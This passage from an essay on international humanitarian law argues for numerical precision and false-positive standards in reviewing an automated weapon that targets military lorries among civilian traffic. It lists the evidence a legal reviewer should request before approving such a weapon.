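A numerical standard also gives observers in the field limits they can check by counting vehicles, whereas two honest officers may disagree indefinitely about whether a doubt is substantial. If the rules required 90% precision, the attacker could use the weapon in clear air only where there were no more than about 211 civilian vehicles for the 20 lorries. In dust, the limit would be about 70. At the staging area, no more than one of the 20 lorries could have returned to civilian use.

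The ICRC objects that deciding whether something is a military objective involves judgements that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". That is right about the legal classification, but once people have decided that the lorries are lawful targets, they can measure how often the weapon mistakes a van for a lorry.

A more practical worry is that commanders would treat a minimum as sufficient. A commander whose weapon reached 90% might stop looking for easy ways to reach 99%. A universal figure would also not account for the difference between a convoy about to attack and one parked for the week, and it would be as hard to justify as the 200-metre standard in the Gotovina case.

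These objections apply more to setting a single figure in a treaty than to using numbers at all. Armed forces already adopt stricter standards than the law requires. Schmitt and Schauss note that the American requirement of "positive identification" is partly such a policy, and that in 2013 the United States required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. An army's rules of engagement could similarly set a minimum precision for each type of mission and a cap on the expected number of wrongful strikes. Meeting both should be necessary for an attack but never sufficient, because the commander must still take every other feasible precaution.

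### What a reviewer should ask for

The law supplies no error rate, population or testing method, and the statistics supply neither the legal label nor a judgement about feasibility. An official reviewing the weapon in this example would therefore need evidence of several kinds:

- A written statement of normal use, covering the places, seasons, hours and types of traffic in which the army intends to use the weapon.
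- The grounds for treating the lorries as military objectives, and the sources behind them. Voss, in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, argues that understanding how military intelligence works can improve the protection of civilians. Denmark's manual asks for several types of information, preferably independent of one another.
- Test labels that record what each lorry was carrying at the time, as well as its model.
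- Recall, and a separate false-positive rate for each kind of civilian vehicle, with the number of vehicles tested. If the weapon flags none of 300 vans, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Supporting a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 vans without an error.
- The same figures for dust, darkness and enemy deception. Where no such tests exist, the reviewer should see the assumptions behind any estimate.
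- A range for the expected traffic in each type of mission, with the resulting precision and number of wrongful strikes at both ends of the range.
- A comparison with the alternatives, including a stricter threshold, human confirmation, a different hour and a different weapon. For each one, the army should estimate how many lorries it would miss and how many civilian vehicles it would spare.
- A time limit on each check of the lorries' status, and a tested way to call off the attack.
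- A record of what the commander knew at launch and of everything the weapon flagged. Investigators need the first to judge whether the commander's belief was reasonable, and engineers need the second to correct the error rates.

With good evidence of this kind, a reviewer could approve the weapon for staging areas that observers have checked within the past hour, and perhaps for the highway under curfew. The two figures in the original test report, 95% and 1%, would not be enough to approve it for either.
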